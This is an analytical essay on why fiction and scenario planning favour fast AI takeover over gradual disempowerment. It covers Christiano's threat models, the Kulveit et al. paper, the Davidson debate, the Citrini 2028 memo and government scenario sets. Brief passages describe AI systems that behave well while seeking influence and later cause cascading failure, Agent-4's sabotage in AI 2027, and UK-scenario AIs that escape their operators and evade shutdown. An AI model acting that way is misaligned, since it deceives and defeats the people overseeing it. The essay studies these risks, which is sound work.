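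In the slow catastrophe that Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", people would get richer for a while, and well-informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. He warns that there may never be a single moment when people agree that things have gone badly wrong, so a writer would have no obvious scene for the climax. A country that tried to stop would fall behind economically and militarily. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said the process would be hard to reverse later because, once society has delegated its work to something like 100 billion AI workers, almost everyone doing anything in the world is an AI that doesn't want to go back.

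Christiano also describes "going out with a bang", which is closer to a thriller. Some AI systems seek influence and behave well for as long as that helps them. Then a war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster sets off a cascade of failures from which people can't recover, but many systems fail together and no single one is the villain. Christiano adds that if takeoff is fast enough, the same problems will occur inside an AI laboratory instead of across the world. A fast takeoff therefore gives a writer a deadline and a smaller setting, such as the few dozen people around one company in AI 2027, whereas a dramatization of the slow version has to cover an entire economy.

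Christiano wrote that none of his concerns were new. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom had listed slow "whimpers" among the risks to humanity, and in 2016 Scott Alexander wrote about automated companies that trade only with one another. In 2024 Andrew Critch, another AI safety researcher, put a 50% chance on humanity gradually ceding control to AI and dying out as a result, with the last deaths most likely between 2040 and 2050. On that forecast, the slow catastrophe would take less time than American factories took to adopt electric motors.

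### Why institutions might stop serving people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) give the fullest version of the argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They say that people influence institutions in two ways. One is through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. The other exists because institutions have always needed human work and judgement to function. This second kind of influence is easy to overlook because every society has had it.

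In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending equals about 70% of GDP. People spend their wages on what they want, which gives firms a reason to supply it. If AI can do the work better and more cheaply, firms that keep human staff will lose business to firms that don't. Most people would then lose their wages, and therefore most of their influence as customers.

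States also need people, as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments extended schooling and political rights partly for this reason, and that states living off oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less accountable to them. Soldiers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but an automated force might obey it. Culture has had a similar safeguard, because an ideology that ruins its followers tends to disappear with them. AI systems could keep such an ideology going without any human followers.

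Protecting people in one area can make them more vulnerable in another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. People can still buy food, but they now rely on the government for their income, and the government no longer needs them. This could happen even if every AI system follows its instructions.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish *relative* disempowerment, in which people stay rich but lose influence, from *absolute* disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. The first could lead to the second. In an invented example, people at first receive all of an economy's income of 100 units. The economy then grows to 10,000 units and their share falls to 5%, or 500 units. They are five times richer, but they no longer decide how the other 95% is spent. If the price of land has risen a hundredfold along with total income, their 500 units buy only a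 twentieth as much land as the 100 units did.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the paper, described much the same sequence to the interviewer Rob Wiblin in August 2025. At first, life would probably look really good for the average person, with cheap goods and excellent services. The frightening phase would come after the machine economy had doubled many times and some basic resource, perhaps land or power, had become scarce again. A faithful story would therefore have a long middle in which the characters have little to complain about.

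### A planet full of factories

L Rudolf L, who writes about AI under that name, tried to tell a slow AI catastrophe as a story in *A Disneyland Without Children* (2023). The title comes from Bostrom, who imagined a society full of technological marvels with nobody there to benefit. In a later note on the story, L Rudolf L finds it striking that so few concrete fictional descriptions of realistic AI catastrophe exist, and says the exceptions are about fast takeoffs and direct takeover. He thinks slower catastrophes make up a large part of the danger that many people expect, and researchers surveyed in 2021 did not rate sudden takeover as by far the most likely route. He admits that a story about many actors following local incentives into a collective loss of control seems boring at first glance.

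His solution was to begin after the catastrophe. Two explorers, Alice and Charlie, orbit a silent planet covered in grey factories. Driverless convoys run on perfect schedules, and an assembly line makes purple plush toys for no one. In a cave the explorers find a skeleton and a disk holding a film of the planet's history. The film covers the whole loss of control in 29 headlines near its end, which run from the automation of office work through a year of 21% economic growth, a failed attempt to ban profit-maximising AIs, and trains that run over a crowd of revolutionaries without slowing down. Then the last survivor, rich on paper and starving, speaks to the camera.

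L Rudolf L opens with the ruins, which turns a gradual process into a mystery and makes the reader want to know what happened to the toys' owners. The headlines skip the uneventful years. The story's deadline comes from a separate disaster, something called the Blight, which is swallowing stars at a third of the speed of light and heading for the explorers' home. Most of the suspense comes from the Blight and the expedition. L Rudolf L found a good way to frame a slow catastrophe, but he didn't show that the catastrophe itself could hold a reader for a whole story.

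Some readers liked it a lot, and one uses it to explain AI risk to left-leaning friends who dislike the idea that AI could be powerful. Another found the explorers' banter distracting. The most detailed criticism was about economics. A reader asked who buys the factories' products, what happened to services such as restaurants, and why shareholders didn't sell when they saw where the companies were heading.

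L Rudolf L replied that AIs trained to keep offices stocked would go on buying furniture from AIs trained to sell it, and that if worried investors sold their shares, someone else would buy them. But he conceded that it isn't obvious who would buy the plush toys once people were gone. He had chosen the products for simplicity, variety and storytelling value, without working out which trades were most likely to survive. The toys are the story's most memorable image but its weakest piece of economics. AI 2027 made a similar choice in keeping the scene where OpenBrain discovers Agent-4's sabotage, so the needs of a story can distort slow futures as well as fast ones.

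His remark about scarcity is one well-read person's impression, mostly of a single online community, and he names only two fast-takeover stories as exceptions. Two stories against one would be a very small sample for estimating a selection ratio. L Rudolf L has also written that concrete stories about transformative AI are lacking in general, especially hopeful ones.

### Visitors, survivors and planners

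Writers have since tried other techniques. BlueDot Impact's *Gradual Disempowerment Summary* (2025), written for people taking AI safety courses, opens with "you" living in 2040. You have plenty of money, personalised entertainment and charming AI companions, and only gradually notice that you have no job and no power to change anything. Because readers encounter this world all at once, they can be shocked by conditions that its inhabitants got used to over years. The technique works well for a page or two, but it describes a situation without explaining how the world got there.

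The narrator of the short story *The Unfathered* (2026) looks back on eleven years spent "making minds" for a company that no longer matters. The story begins with the genealogy from Adam to Noah in Genesis, which the narrator calls "a horror story told slowly enough to be survived". A narrator who knows the ending can pick out the ordinary day that turned out to matter, which someone living through the change couldn't do. L Rudolf L returned to the subject in 2025 with a history of the years 2025 to 2040, and a widely read 2026 story about an economic crisis in 2028 is also told in retrospect.

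In *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, a single AI system that seems friendly takes control over several years. The story keeps the slow pace but adds a villain, unlike the future that Kulveit and colleagues describe. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) focuses on institutions, but it is an academic paper set "circa 2049" and has no characters. Sahoo argues that governments attend to visible crises over invisible structural risks, and that this habit would help to remove people from decisions. If so, the preference for visible crises that makes it hard to interest readers in slow futures would also make those futures more likely.

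### What climate writers found

Environmental writers have argued about these difficulties for much longer. The literary scholar Rob Nixon introduced the term "slow violence" in his 2011 book *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor*. He meant harm that happens gradually and out of sight and that people often don't recognise as violence, such as poisoned groundwater or the cancers that follow a chemical leak. Journalists report an explosion but mostly don't cover its effects over the next 30 years. Nixon asked how writers could find stories and images strong enough to convey such delayed effects.

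One of his examples is Indra Sinha's novel *Animal's People* (2007), based on the 1984 gas disaster at Bhopal in India. The narrator is a young man who calls himself Animal because the poison bent his spine so badly that he walks on all fours. Sinha shows decades of contamination through one person's body, and Animal's rude, funny voice keeps the book from reading like a report. A writer on AI could also follow one person, but would find the harm harder to show, because someone who is losing influence may look healthy.

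In *The Great Derangement* (2016), the Indian novelist Amitav Ghosh asks why so little serious fiction deals with climate change. Part of his answer is that the modern realist novel developed alongside a belief in a regular, predictable world, and that novelists filled their books with everyday detail and pushed extraordinary events into the background. Ghosh was caught in a freak tornado in Delhi in 1978 but has never managed to use it in a novel, because readers would find it contrived. By this reasoning, literary novelists should find a slow loss of control easier to write about than an intelligence explosion. The preference for fast futures may therefore be more a feature of thrillers and science fiction than of storytelling in general.

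Ghosh's other explanation fits AI better. He recalls John Updike's review of *Cities of Salt*, Abdelrahman Munif's novel about the arrival of the oil industry in a desert kingdom. Updike complained that the book hardly felt like a novel because it dealt with people in the mass and lacked an individual moral adventure. Ghosh thinks novelists turned away from collective experience just as humanity acquired a problem that can only be understood collectively. Gradual disempowerment is also such a problem, since no single person's decision causes it or could prevent it.

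The science fiction writer Ursula Le Guin traced this taste to prehistory. Her 1986 essay "The Carrier Bag Theory of Fiction" says that early people outside the coldest regions gathered 65% to 80% of their food. But it is hard to tell a gripping tale about picking wild oats, so the stories were about mammoth hunters. This selection effect is much like the one that may favour laboratories over hospitals. Le Guin proposed thinking of a novel as a bag that holds many things in relation to one another, where conflict is only one of the contents and a hero looks out of place. The headlines in *A Disneyland Without Children* are a small collection of this kind, though L Rudolf L still placed them within a space adventure.

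### Novels in which things change slowly

Many celebrated novels make slow change absorbing. Thomas Mann's *Buddenbrooks* (1901), which the Nobel committee singled out in awarding Mann the 1929 prize, follows a merchant family's decline over four generations. Mann shows the decline through dinners, weddings, business failures and funerals, which have dates and bring the family together, so readers can compare each occasion with the last. In Chinua Achebe's *Things Fall Apart* (1958), which has sold many millions of copies, the main character returns from seven years in exile to find missionaries and a colonial court established in his village. His absence lets Achebe present years of change as a shock.

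Giuseppe Tomasi di Lampedusa's *The Leopard* (1958) comes closest to a story of gradual disempowerment. A Sicilian prince keeps his palaces and manners while power passes to newly rich men he considers vulgar. He understands what is happening but can't find a way to stop it. Duvenaud illustrates gradual disempowerment with the English aristocrats, who owned the land and knew the industrialists but mostly failed to share in the new wealth. A plot can also center on an institution. Kim Stanley Robinson built *The Ministry for the Future* (2020) around an international climate agency, though it opens with a heatwave that kills millions of people in India.

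These books show that a writer can make slow change gripping, but they don't show how often writers succeed, because readers have forgotten the dull family sagas. The novelists also had advantages that a writer on AI lacks. Mann drew on his own family's history, and Lampedusa's readers knew how Italy's unification had turned out. Someone writing about 2050 has to invent the laws, jobs and customs, then show them changing over several hundred pages. Slow AI stories may be scarce partly because they take much more work to write, even if readers would enjoy them as much as fast ones.

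### Readers who doubt the mechanism

Gradual disempowerment has done better as an argument than as fiction. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026) includes a long podcast interview, a course summary and an overview by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. Some close readers of the original paper remain unconvinced, mostly for reasons other than boredom.

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, responded to the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) after spending a couple of days on it. He accepts that people would lose their wages, but points out that some would still own the machines. If AIs earn nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition between easily copied workers should push those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Humans with money would also decide which culture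 sells. Davidson therefore expects a small group to become extremely powerful, which he considers a serious danger, but he doesn't expect everyone to be disempowered.

Davidson also asks how the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would lose control if their AI systems were aligned, meaning roughly that they did what people wanted and told them the truth. The systems would warn the leaders, who would be few enough to make a deal. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. If the harms were equal, the expected harm would also be a tenth as large. He adds that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond, with help from better AI. On his figures, a planner who cared only about stakes could reasonably put this risk aside for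 now.

Kulveit replied in the comments that owning something isn't the same as controlling it. Britain still collects taxes in the king's name, but the king has almost no say in how the government spends them. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. He argued that money doesn't protect people from cultural influence either. His example was anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, which can influence what Elon Musk thinks although Musk is more than ten million times richer than the people running them. He expects a government's AI systems to be loyal to the institution rather than to the person nominally in charge.

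Another reader objected that kings didn't lose power quietly. Charles I and Louis XVI were beheaded, and later British monarchs gave up power with those examples in mind. In this view, the history of monarchy looks more like a violent AI takeover that frightens other countries into surrender.

One of Kulveit's co-authors said that Davidson had examined the economy separately, when the paper's point was that losses in the economy, culture and politics reinforce one another. Davidson asked why the three, which start out fairly good, wouldn't just as readily keep one another good. The paper's argument has a gap here, because feedback amplifies change in either direction and doesn't determine which direction comes first. Kulveit and colleagues would have to answer that competition pushes firms, states and media to replace people at the same time. Davidson answers that owners, officials and truthful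 AI advisers would push back harder. Nobody has measured either force, and the two sides also mean different things by "aligned".

Davidson complains that the paper isn't concrete enough about how such a small group would lose power. Duvenaud conceded to Wiblin that he has no "slam-dunk story" for how humans would fail to keep even a small share of the income. He also said that the future he thinks most likely begins with gradual disempowerment and then ends in a failure of alignment or a much faster takeover. Doubts about the mechanism are therefore hard to separate from the lack of a story. By the AI Futures Project's test, repeated failures to write a believable story would be a reason to doubt that this future will happen.

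Davidson then tried to write such a story. In his version, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several power blocs. People prefer AI systems that flatter them, and come to believe it is fine for AIs to use resources for their own ends. Hundreds of executives and officials could stop this, but they distrust one another too much to agree. Davidson found the result more convincing than he had expected, though he still thought changes on such a scale were unlikely. This may be because he filled in steps that the paper had left out, but psychologists have also found that explaining how something might happen can by itself make it seem more likely.

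## The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis: an adoption story that spread

One story about AI spreading through the economy did reach a very large audience. On Sunday 22 February 2026, Citrini Research, which sells investment research on the newsletter platform Substack, posted "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis". In this scenario, companies replace office workers with AI agents (systems that carry out whole tasks on their own), the workers cut their spending, and loans that depended on their incomes start to look unsafe. Purchasing managers, executives, lenders and regulators drive the plot. US shares fell sharply the next day, and many commentators blamed the story.

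### A memo from the future

Alap Shah, an investor, asked whether optimism about AI could turn out to be correct and still be bad news. He and Citrini worked out an answer together, and then Citrini wrote the scenario and Shah wrote two companion pieces.

In the preface, Citrini calls the piece "a scenario, not a prediction" and hopes it will prepare readers for "left tail risks", an investor's term for unlikely but very bad outcomes. Citrini gives no probability for the scenario. Shah described the piece as a stress test of the financial system, according to Business Today (2026).

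The scenario is written as a memo to investors, with the real date crossed out and replaced by 30 June 2028. The narrator reports that morning's unemployment figure, 10.2%, and then recounts the two years that led to it. The last lines return to February 2026 and remind readers that the crisis hasn't begun.

Five weeks earlier, Citrini had published a much more optimistic forecast. *Macro Memo* (2026), written for paying subscribers, found "few reasons to be bearish on the US economy" and expected productivity gains from AI to outweigh job cuts. The two texts don't strictly conflict, because the scenario's stock market also booms until October 2026. But for the scenario, Citrini had picked a future it considered neglected, and did not claim it was the most likely one. The scenario reached far more people than the forecast, as a high selection ratio would predict, although the paywall would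 have kept most people from reading the forecast anyway.

### From software contracts to mortgages

The story starts in late 2025, when AI coding tools improve so much that a good programmer can copy the main functions of many business software products within weeks. Customers can usually get a lower price just by threatening to do this, and one purchasing manager wins a 30% discount. ServiceNow, a real company that charges for each person who uses its software, also loses revenue whenever its customers cut staff. It lays off 15% of its workers and spends the savings on AI.

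Citrini illustrates this with a company that has cut its annual spending on employees from $100 million to $70 million and raised its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its AI budget has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen by 14%. A drop in sales therefore doesn't stop companies from buying AI, because they buy it to save money.

Consumers adopt agents too. Software on their phones compares prices, renegotiates subscriptions and avoids card fees, which hurts delivery apps, insurers, estate agents and payment companies. These businesses had relied on customers being too busy or too bored to look for a better deal.

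By Citrini's figures, white-collar workers hold half of US jobs and do about three quarters of discretionary spending. In the story, a product manager who earned $180,000 at Salesforce ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and people like her push down other drivers' pay. Every 2% fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3% to 4%. Companies that sell to consumers then earn less, buy more AI to protect their profits, and lay off more people.

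The crisis reaches the financial system through private credit, or loans from investment funds instead of banks. Funds had lent heavily to software companies, assuming that customers would keep renewing their subscriptions. When borrowers default, some of the losses fall on life insurers that the same investment firms own. Regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital, which forces them to raise money or sell assets in a falling market. The narrator worries most about the $13 trillion mortgage market, where borrowers had excellent credit until their careers collapsed. Mortgage arrears are still well below 2008 levels when the memo ends.

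| Date in the story | Event |
|---|---|
| October 2026 | The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, peaks near 8,000; ServiceNow's shares fall 18% |
| Second quarter of 2027 | The US is in recession |
| Third quarter of 2027 | New unemployment claims reach 487,000, the most since April 2020 |
| September 2027 | Zendesk, a customer-service software company, defaults on a $5 billion loan |
| November 2027 | Markets crash |
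| June 2028 | Unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 is 38% below its peak |

### The audience and the sell-off

Nobody has a reliable count of the readers. The newsletter Baseline Crypto reported over 22 million views of the memo on X alone, while *Why History Can’t Prepare Us for What’s Coming*, a Hidden Forces podcast episode with Shah, reports more than 4.5 million impressions for the whole series. Both figures include people who scrolled past, so they aren't comparable with the million visitors to AI 2027's website.

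The memo had a ready audience because Citrini already had the top finance newsletter on Substack, according to Lichtenberg's *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (2026). Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 crash, also shared it with the comment "And you think I'm bearish", according to Hybrid Horizons' *The 2028 Global Intelligence Dividend*.

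On Monday 23 February, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell more than 800 points, or 1.7%. The market columnist DePorre (2026) called the memo the "primary reason" for the selling. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested more cautiously that this may have been the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

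The pattern of losses suggests that the memo was partly to blame. Semafor's *Viral AI thought experiment drives tech sell-off* (2026) reports that the losses were concentrated in the sectors the memo describes, and The Edge Singapore lists delivery and payments companies alongside software. Investors had been worrying about software for weeks, but the losses at delivery apps and card companies point more specifically to Citrini's memo, which featured both prominently.

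However, some of the day's most reported losses are harder to attribute to Citrini's memo. Small (2026) reports in *The Dow Dropped 800 Points* that IBM fell 13%, its worst day since 2000, and that Datadog, CrowdStrike and Zscaler each lost more than 9%. The memo mentions none of the four. IBM is one of the Dow's 30 companies, so its fall helped pull down the index. Investors may have sold these shares because the memo made them afraid of AI in general, but they could also have been reacting to other news.

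The timing is ambiguous as well. The memo had been public since Sunday afternoon in New York, but the S&P 500 opened roughly flat on Monday and briefly rose, according to Sosnick (2026) in *Mr. Market's Malign Mood*. Semafor mentions uncertainty about tariffs as another cause. A similar sell-off had also happened without the memo. On 12 February, the S&P 500 fell 1.6% as investors sold shares in companies that might lose out to AI, Fortune (2026) reported. J.P. Morgan estimated that software companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value by then, according to a separate Fortune article (2026).

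The memo probably made Monday's market losses worse, but these reports can't show by how much. A better test would compare the companies Citrini named with similar companies it left out, after allowing for how each usually moves with the market.

### Objections from economists and engineers

The best-known reply came from Frank Flight of Citadel Securities, a large trading firm. Lichtenberg summarises several of his arguments. The most basic is that if AI lets companies produce more at lower cost, prices fall or profits rise. Lower prices leave consumers with more to spend, and owners spend, invest or pay tax on their profits. Flight argues that the crisis requires labour income to collapse completely and profits to go entirely unspent.

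That overstates what the scenario requires. In the memo, workers' share of national income falls from 56% to 46%. If workers spend 90 cents of each dollar and owners spend 40, that shift would cut consumer spending by 5% of national income, even though owners are still spending. Total demand would fall unless investment, exports and government spending made up the difference. Citrini also describes a huge boom in data centres, which would make up part of it, but never works out the net effect.

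Flight argues that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than the world uses today, so the price of computing would rise, and companies would stop replacing people once a machine cost more than a person. Citrini's narrator describes an AI agent that does the work of a product manager for $200 a month. The manager costs $180,000 a year, or $15,000 a month, so the agent's price could rise 75-fold before the manager became cheaper. The objection therefore depends mostly on whether a $200 agent could really do the manager's whole job.

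He also points out that advertised jobs for software engineers rose 11% in the year to early 2026, and that daily use of generative AI at work was "unexpectedly stable". The rise in job advertisements is weak evidence against the memo, in which they fall sharply only in November and December 2026. The stable use matters more, because Citrini's plot depends on AI use accelerating very soon.

*The Convergence Problem* challenges the first step in the scenario. A company that rents software also pays the vendor to take responsibility for security, legal compliance and breakdowns, which the company would have to handle itself if it built its own. Citrini partly allows for this, since most customers in the story only threaten to leave. But purchasing managers and vendors would eventually find out whether the threat was credible.

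Citrini anticipates the common objection that new technology has destroyed jobs for two centuries and then created others. The narrator argues that AI will also be able to do the new jobs. Flight replies that much work is physical or depends on relationships and supervision, and he expects AI to help people do this work more often than it replaces them.

Other economists found part of the scenario plausible. In Britain's early industrial period, output per person grew while wages stagnated, a pattern the economist Robert Allen named the "Engels' pause". Lichtenberg reports that Allen thinks the US and Britain have been in another one since the early 1970s. This history supports Citrini's claim that workers can miss out on growth for a long time. It gives less support to the scenario's two-year crash, because these pauses lasted for decades without one.

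The government could also replace the lost spending by sending people money, as it did during the pandemic. In the memo, politicians are still arguing about this seven months after the crash. Shah wants governments to consider taxing windfall gains from AI to offset job losses, according to TelecomLive's *Citrini Research flags AI ‘ghost GDP’ risk*.

### Writers and readers with money at stake

Citrini promises its subscribers that they will "never have to ask 'what's the trade?'", and the free memo ends with an invitation to subscribe. Eleven days earlier, the firm had told readers that investors were moving out of software and into physical materials, and recommended companies that might benefit. A fall in software shares suited that argument. Shah runs a long-short fund, which can profit from falling shares as well as rising ones. These interests are a reason for caution, but they aren't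 evidence that either Citrini or Shah wrote the scenario to move prices.

Readers' financial interests may explain more of the memo's success. Someone who owns software shares has a reason to finish a long memo about software companies going bankrupt, even if it is badly written. Even investors who don't believe it may sell if they expect others to. In a forum thread that james22 started, one member called the memo "a great work of fiction" but added that huge changes were coming and it was hard to know where to put his money.

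### How much the plot depends on speed

The memo is close to a diffusion-led scenario, because most of its events happen when companies and consumers start using AI. But every round of job losses begins with AI getting better and cheaper. By June 2028, agents complete research tasks that take many weeks, and the best of them are smarter than almost everyone at almost everything. If the models had stopped improving in 2026, software companies would still have had to cut their prices, but laid-off workers could have moved into jobs that AI couldn't do.

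Adoption is even more extreme, with the typical American's daily use of AI growing tenfold between the end of 2026 and March 2027. American factories, by comparison, took decades to switch to electric motors. Citrini explains the speed by arguing that companies threatened by AI can't delay adopting it. This is a reasonable answer to Narayanan and Kapoor for software firms but a weaker one for hospitals. Events in the story also move faster than the AI 2027 team or Narayanan and Kapoor expected, since both groups thought early 2029 would probably look ordinary.

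Politics, by contrast, has to stay slow for the plot to work, and the narrator says that "the real villain is time". If Congress acted as quickly as the companies, the story might end in 2027 with a large relief programme.

### Dates from the stock market

Like some fiction about slow AI catastrophes, the memo has a narrator who looks back on what happened. Real company names and nine invented news headlines make the story look like a record of events. Citrini had raised a similar worry in March 2025 in a more conventional article, whose subtitle asked about an "AI-Powered" and "White-Collar" recession. That article got fewer than half as many likes as a piece on tariffs three weeks later, according to Citrini Research's own listing. The retrospective form may explain why the memo spread more widely, but by 2026 AI agents were also much better and investors far more nervous.

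A financial story also lets the writer present small percentage changes in adoption as dramatic events. In the memo, ServiceNow's growth in new business slows from 23% to 14%, and its shares fall 18%. Companies report results every quarter and governments publish job figures every month, so the writer has regular dates on which to set these events.

These days don't require rapid adoption, because share prices depend on profits that investors expect far into the future. A standard formula for a company whose payouts grow steadily is:

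*share price = next year's payout ÷ (required return − growth rate)*

Suppose a company will pay $5 a share next year, investors require a 10% return, and they expect growth of 5% a year. The share is worth $100. If they decide that AI will slowly erode the business and cut growth to 3%, the share is worth about $71. The payout the year after next would be only 10 cents lower, but the share price could fall by 29% in an afternoon. A writer could therefore include a market crash in a story in which adoption takes 20 years.

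Such a story would still have a crisis, and Citrini's success can't show whether a story about adoption needs one to hold readers. Bloch's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Boom* is a reply in the same memo form, with the same crossed-out date, in which AI makes people richer. Its narrator reports 3.1% unemployment in the opening lines and adds, "The market barely reacted." If the reply had spread as widely as the original, that would have been good evidence that a crisis is unnecessary, but there are no comparable readership figures.

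## Scenario sets built by governments and institutes

In a scenario set, one team writes all the contrasting futures, whereas Citrini's crisis and Bloch's boom were rival memos by different authors. The team typically lists what is uncertain about AI, combines the possible outcomes and writes up a selection, so the choice of futures doesn't depend on a single plot. If fast futures are common elsewhere mainly because they make better stories, slow ones should be easier to find in these sets.

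### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) built the government's first set in 2023, with help from more than 70 experts. Part of its method was *morphological analysis*, a technique for problems with many interacting parts. The analyst lists the main uncertainties, gives each one a few possible outcomes, and checks each pair of outcomes for compatibility. The analyst then discards any combination that contains an incompatible pair.

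GO-Science chose five uncertainties: AI's capability, access to it, its safety, its adoption and geopolitics. Each had two extreme but plausible outcomes, which made 32 combinations. After checks, 13 remained, and experts voted for the five they judged most diverse and informative.

Both steps leave a lot to judgement. If a team decided that very capable AI could not coincide with low adoption, that alone would remove 8 of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can combine in eight ways. The vote leaves even more room for judgement, since there are 1,287 ways to pick five scenarios from 13.

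The Government Office for Science published the set only in April 2025, in its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, along with research into what members of the public thought of the scenarios. A June 2026 update made job displacement a sixth uncertainty, separate from adoption, because the number of people who use AI and its effect on their jobs can vary independently. The update also scored every scenario from 1 to 5 on each uncertainty.

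| Scenario for 2030 | Capability | Adoption | Job displacement | Adoption spreads about as fast as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 1 | 1 | Electrification in the early 20th century |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 3 | 3 | The internet in the early 21st century |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 4 | 2 | Smartphones in the 2010s |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 5 | 4 | Nothing before it |
| Take-Off | 5 | 4 | 5 | Nothing before it |

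Even the lowest scores describe considerable change. In a scenario that scores 1 for capability, AI is substantially better in 2030 than in 2026, and in one that scores 1 for adoption, people and businesses use AI regularly. The UK government groups the five scenarios by capability, into two where progress slows, two where it continues and one where it takes off.

GO-Science gives no likelihoods for its scenarios. It also leaves out anything the UK government might do, so that officials can test their own policies against each future. This makes sense for a planning tool, but it removes one of the main influences on adoption. GO-Science itself acknowledges that public trust could matter most of all if it led the government to intervene.

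### Two futures with the same AI

The UK government describes AI's abilities in almost the same words in its Slow Burn and Open Frontier scenarios, so comparing these two comes closest to isolating the effect of adoption. In both, progress slows after 2028. AI writes nearly all code and works like a competent assistant on well-defined tasks, but it struggles with open-ended work and original ideas.

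In Slow Burn, legal liability, unreliable systems and public hostility limit what organisations let AI do. Populist parties campaign against AI. Finance and technology firms adopt it anyway, while some hospitals, schools and courts hold back. The economy gains little, and job losses mostly affect junior staff. In Open Frontier, businesses can download cheap models and adapt them to their needs. They give AI more freedom to act, and productivity rises considerably. Firms in the most exposed industries also lay off some middle managers.

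But the two scenarios differ on every uncertainty except capability. Open Frontier has a conflict in East Asia, frequent cyberattacks, and AI systems that occasionally escape their operators and evade shutdown. A reader can't tell how much of the disruption comes from wider use of AI and how much from the attacks.

The other pair with equal capability has a similar problem. Transformation Economy scores only one point higher than Augmented Growth on adoption. The two differ more in who owns the leading systems, how far countries cooperate, and whether AI helps workers or replaces them. Transformation Economy has weaker growth despite its higher adoption, because people who lose their jobs spend less, much as in Citrini's memo, and because profits flow out of Britain.

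None of the five British scenarios combines a capability score of 3 or more with an adoption score below 4. GO-Science generally assumed that people would use AI more as it improved. It concedes that very capable AI could coexist with low adoption if legal, organisational and cultural barriers persisted. Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to this, so the best-known slow account of AI's future has no scenario of its own in the set.

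### How one think tank removed adoption

The second set came from a European think tank, the Centre for Future Generations. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents five scenarios with two endings each. It also uses morphological analysis, but with more variables than the first set.

The Centre for Future Generations began with 25 parameters and kept nine that seemed important for policy and reasonably independent of one another. Each is a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI can make AI research at least three times faster, or whether at least 20 countries, including the US and China, have signed a binding safety agreement. The nine questions have 512 possible combinations of answers but only 144 pairs of answers, so it is easier to check the answers in pairs.

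The team removed the parameter "Quick AI uptake", meaning more than a billion weekly users, because it reasoned that the number of users depends mostly on what AI can do, who develops it, how safe it is to release and how hard companies compete. It removed job losses for a similar reason. A separate parameter for adoption would add little if adoption does follow from capability, but whether it does is one of the main disagreements between the AI 2027 team and Narayanan and Kapoor. The think tank assumed an answer before combining any parameters.

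The Centre for Future Generations presents the finished scenarios along two axes. One runs from a single dominant developer to many competitors, and the other from fast to gradual progress. At the gradual end, AI plateaus before reaching general-purpose agents, and companies build narrower products instead. Someone who expects rapid technical progress but slow adoption has no obvious position on the second axis.

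The slowest scenario, Plateau, assumes that fitting AI into complex business processes "takes years, not months", but its outcome still depends on one company's training run, much as a single vote decides the ending of AI 2027. In 2027, a fictional company called FrontierAI makes one last enormous training run. In the first ending, the result disappoints, AI shares collapse, and most people get time to adapt. Doctors, for instance, learn to cross-check AI's diagnoses. In the second ending, the run succeeds and a rival releases a similar model for anyone to download. That model's safeguards fail within months, and hackers use it to attack shops, transport networks and local governments.

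The Centre for Future Generations also compared its scenarios using graphs of the size of the largest training run and how far AI has automated AI research. It had no equivalent graph for adoption, although the team planned to add economic and social measures. To keep the scenarios manageable, the team avoided going far into day-to-day disruption or changes in particular sectors, which is where a writer interested in diffusion would probably have started.

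### Choosing futures that others had neglected

The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that supports work on emerging technologies, used a much simpler rule to choose the scenarios for *AI Pathways* (2025). It picked two futures that were "often mentioned, but rarely explored in detail". Linda Petrini and Beatrice Erkers wrote them, drawing on interviews and comments from 26 people, including Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum.

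The Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes two scenarios that run to 2035, and presents them as starting points for criticism, not predictions. In the first, Tool AI, people build powerful systems with little ability to act on their own, and try to get most of the benefits of AGI without its risks. In the second, d/acc (decentralised, democratic and defensive acceleration), many separate groups develop technology and give priority to defences against misuse.

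Authors who choose neglected futures counteract the usual selection effect, because they are more likely to write about a future when fewer others do. If enough authors did this, selection ratios would move closer to 1. The Foresight Institute had noticed that discussion centres on a few futures with AGI, short timelines or centralised control. Even a sympathetic podcast, the Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025), introduces the two pathways as alternatives to "the default race toward AGI".

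Neither pathway describes slow adoption, though. They differ from the race, and from each other, in what people build and who controls it. A scenario in which hospitals spend a decade failing to agree on who is liable for AI's mistakes would also have met the institute's rule.

### Sorting by ability or by use

Official planners have also built sets without morphological analysis. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) present the OECD scenarios that appear in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They extended past trends, consulted experts, and rated AI on nine human abilities, such as language, creativity and handling objects. In their four classes of scenario, progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They give no probabilities, but they do give reasons for and against a stall.

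Eight variants change the mix of abilities. One has AI that excels at computer work but not at robotics, and another has AI that forgets. None changes the speed of adoption. Adoption appears mainly as an influence on capability, since investors might put less money into AI if its productivity gains came slowly.

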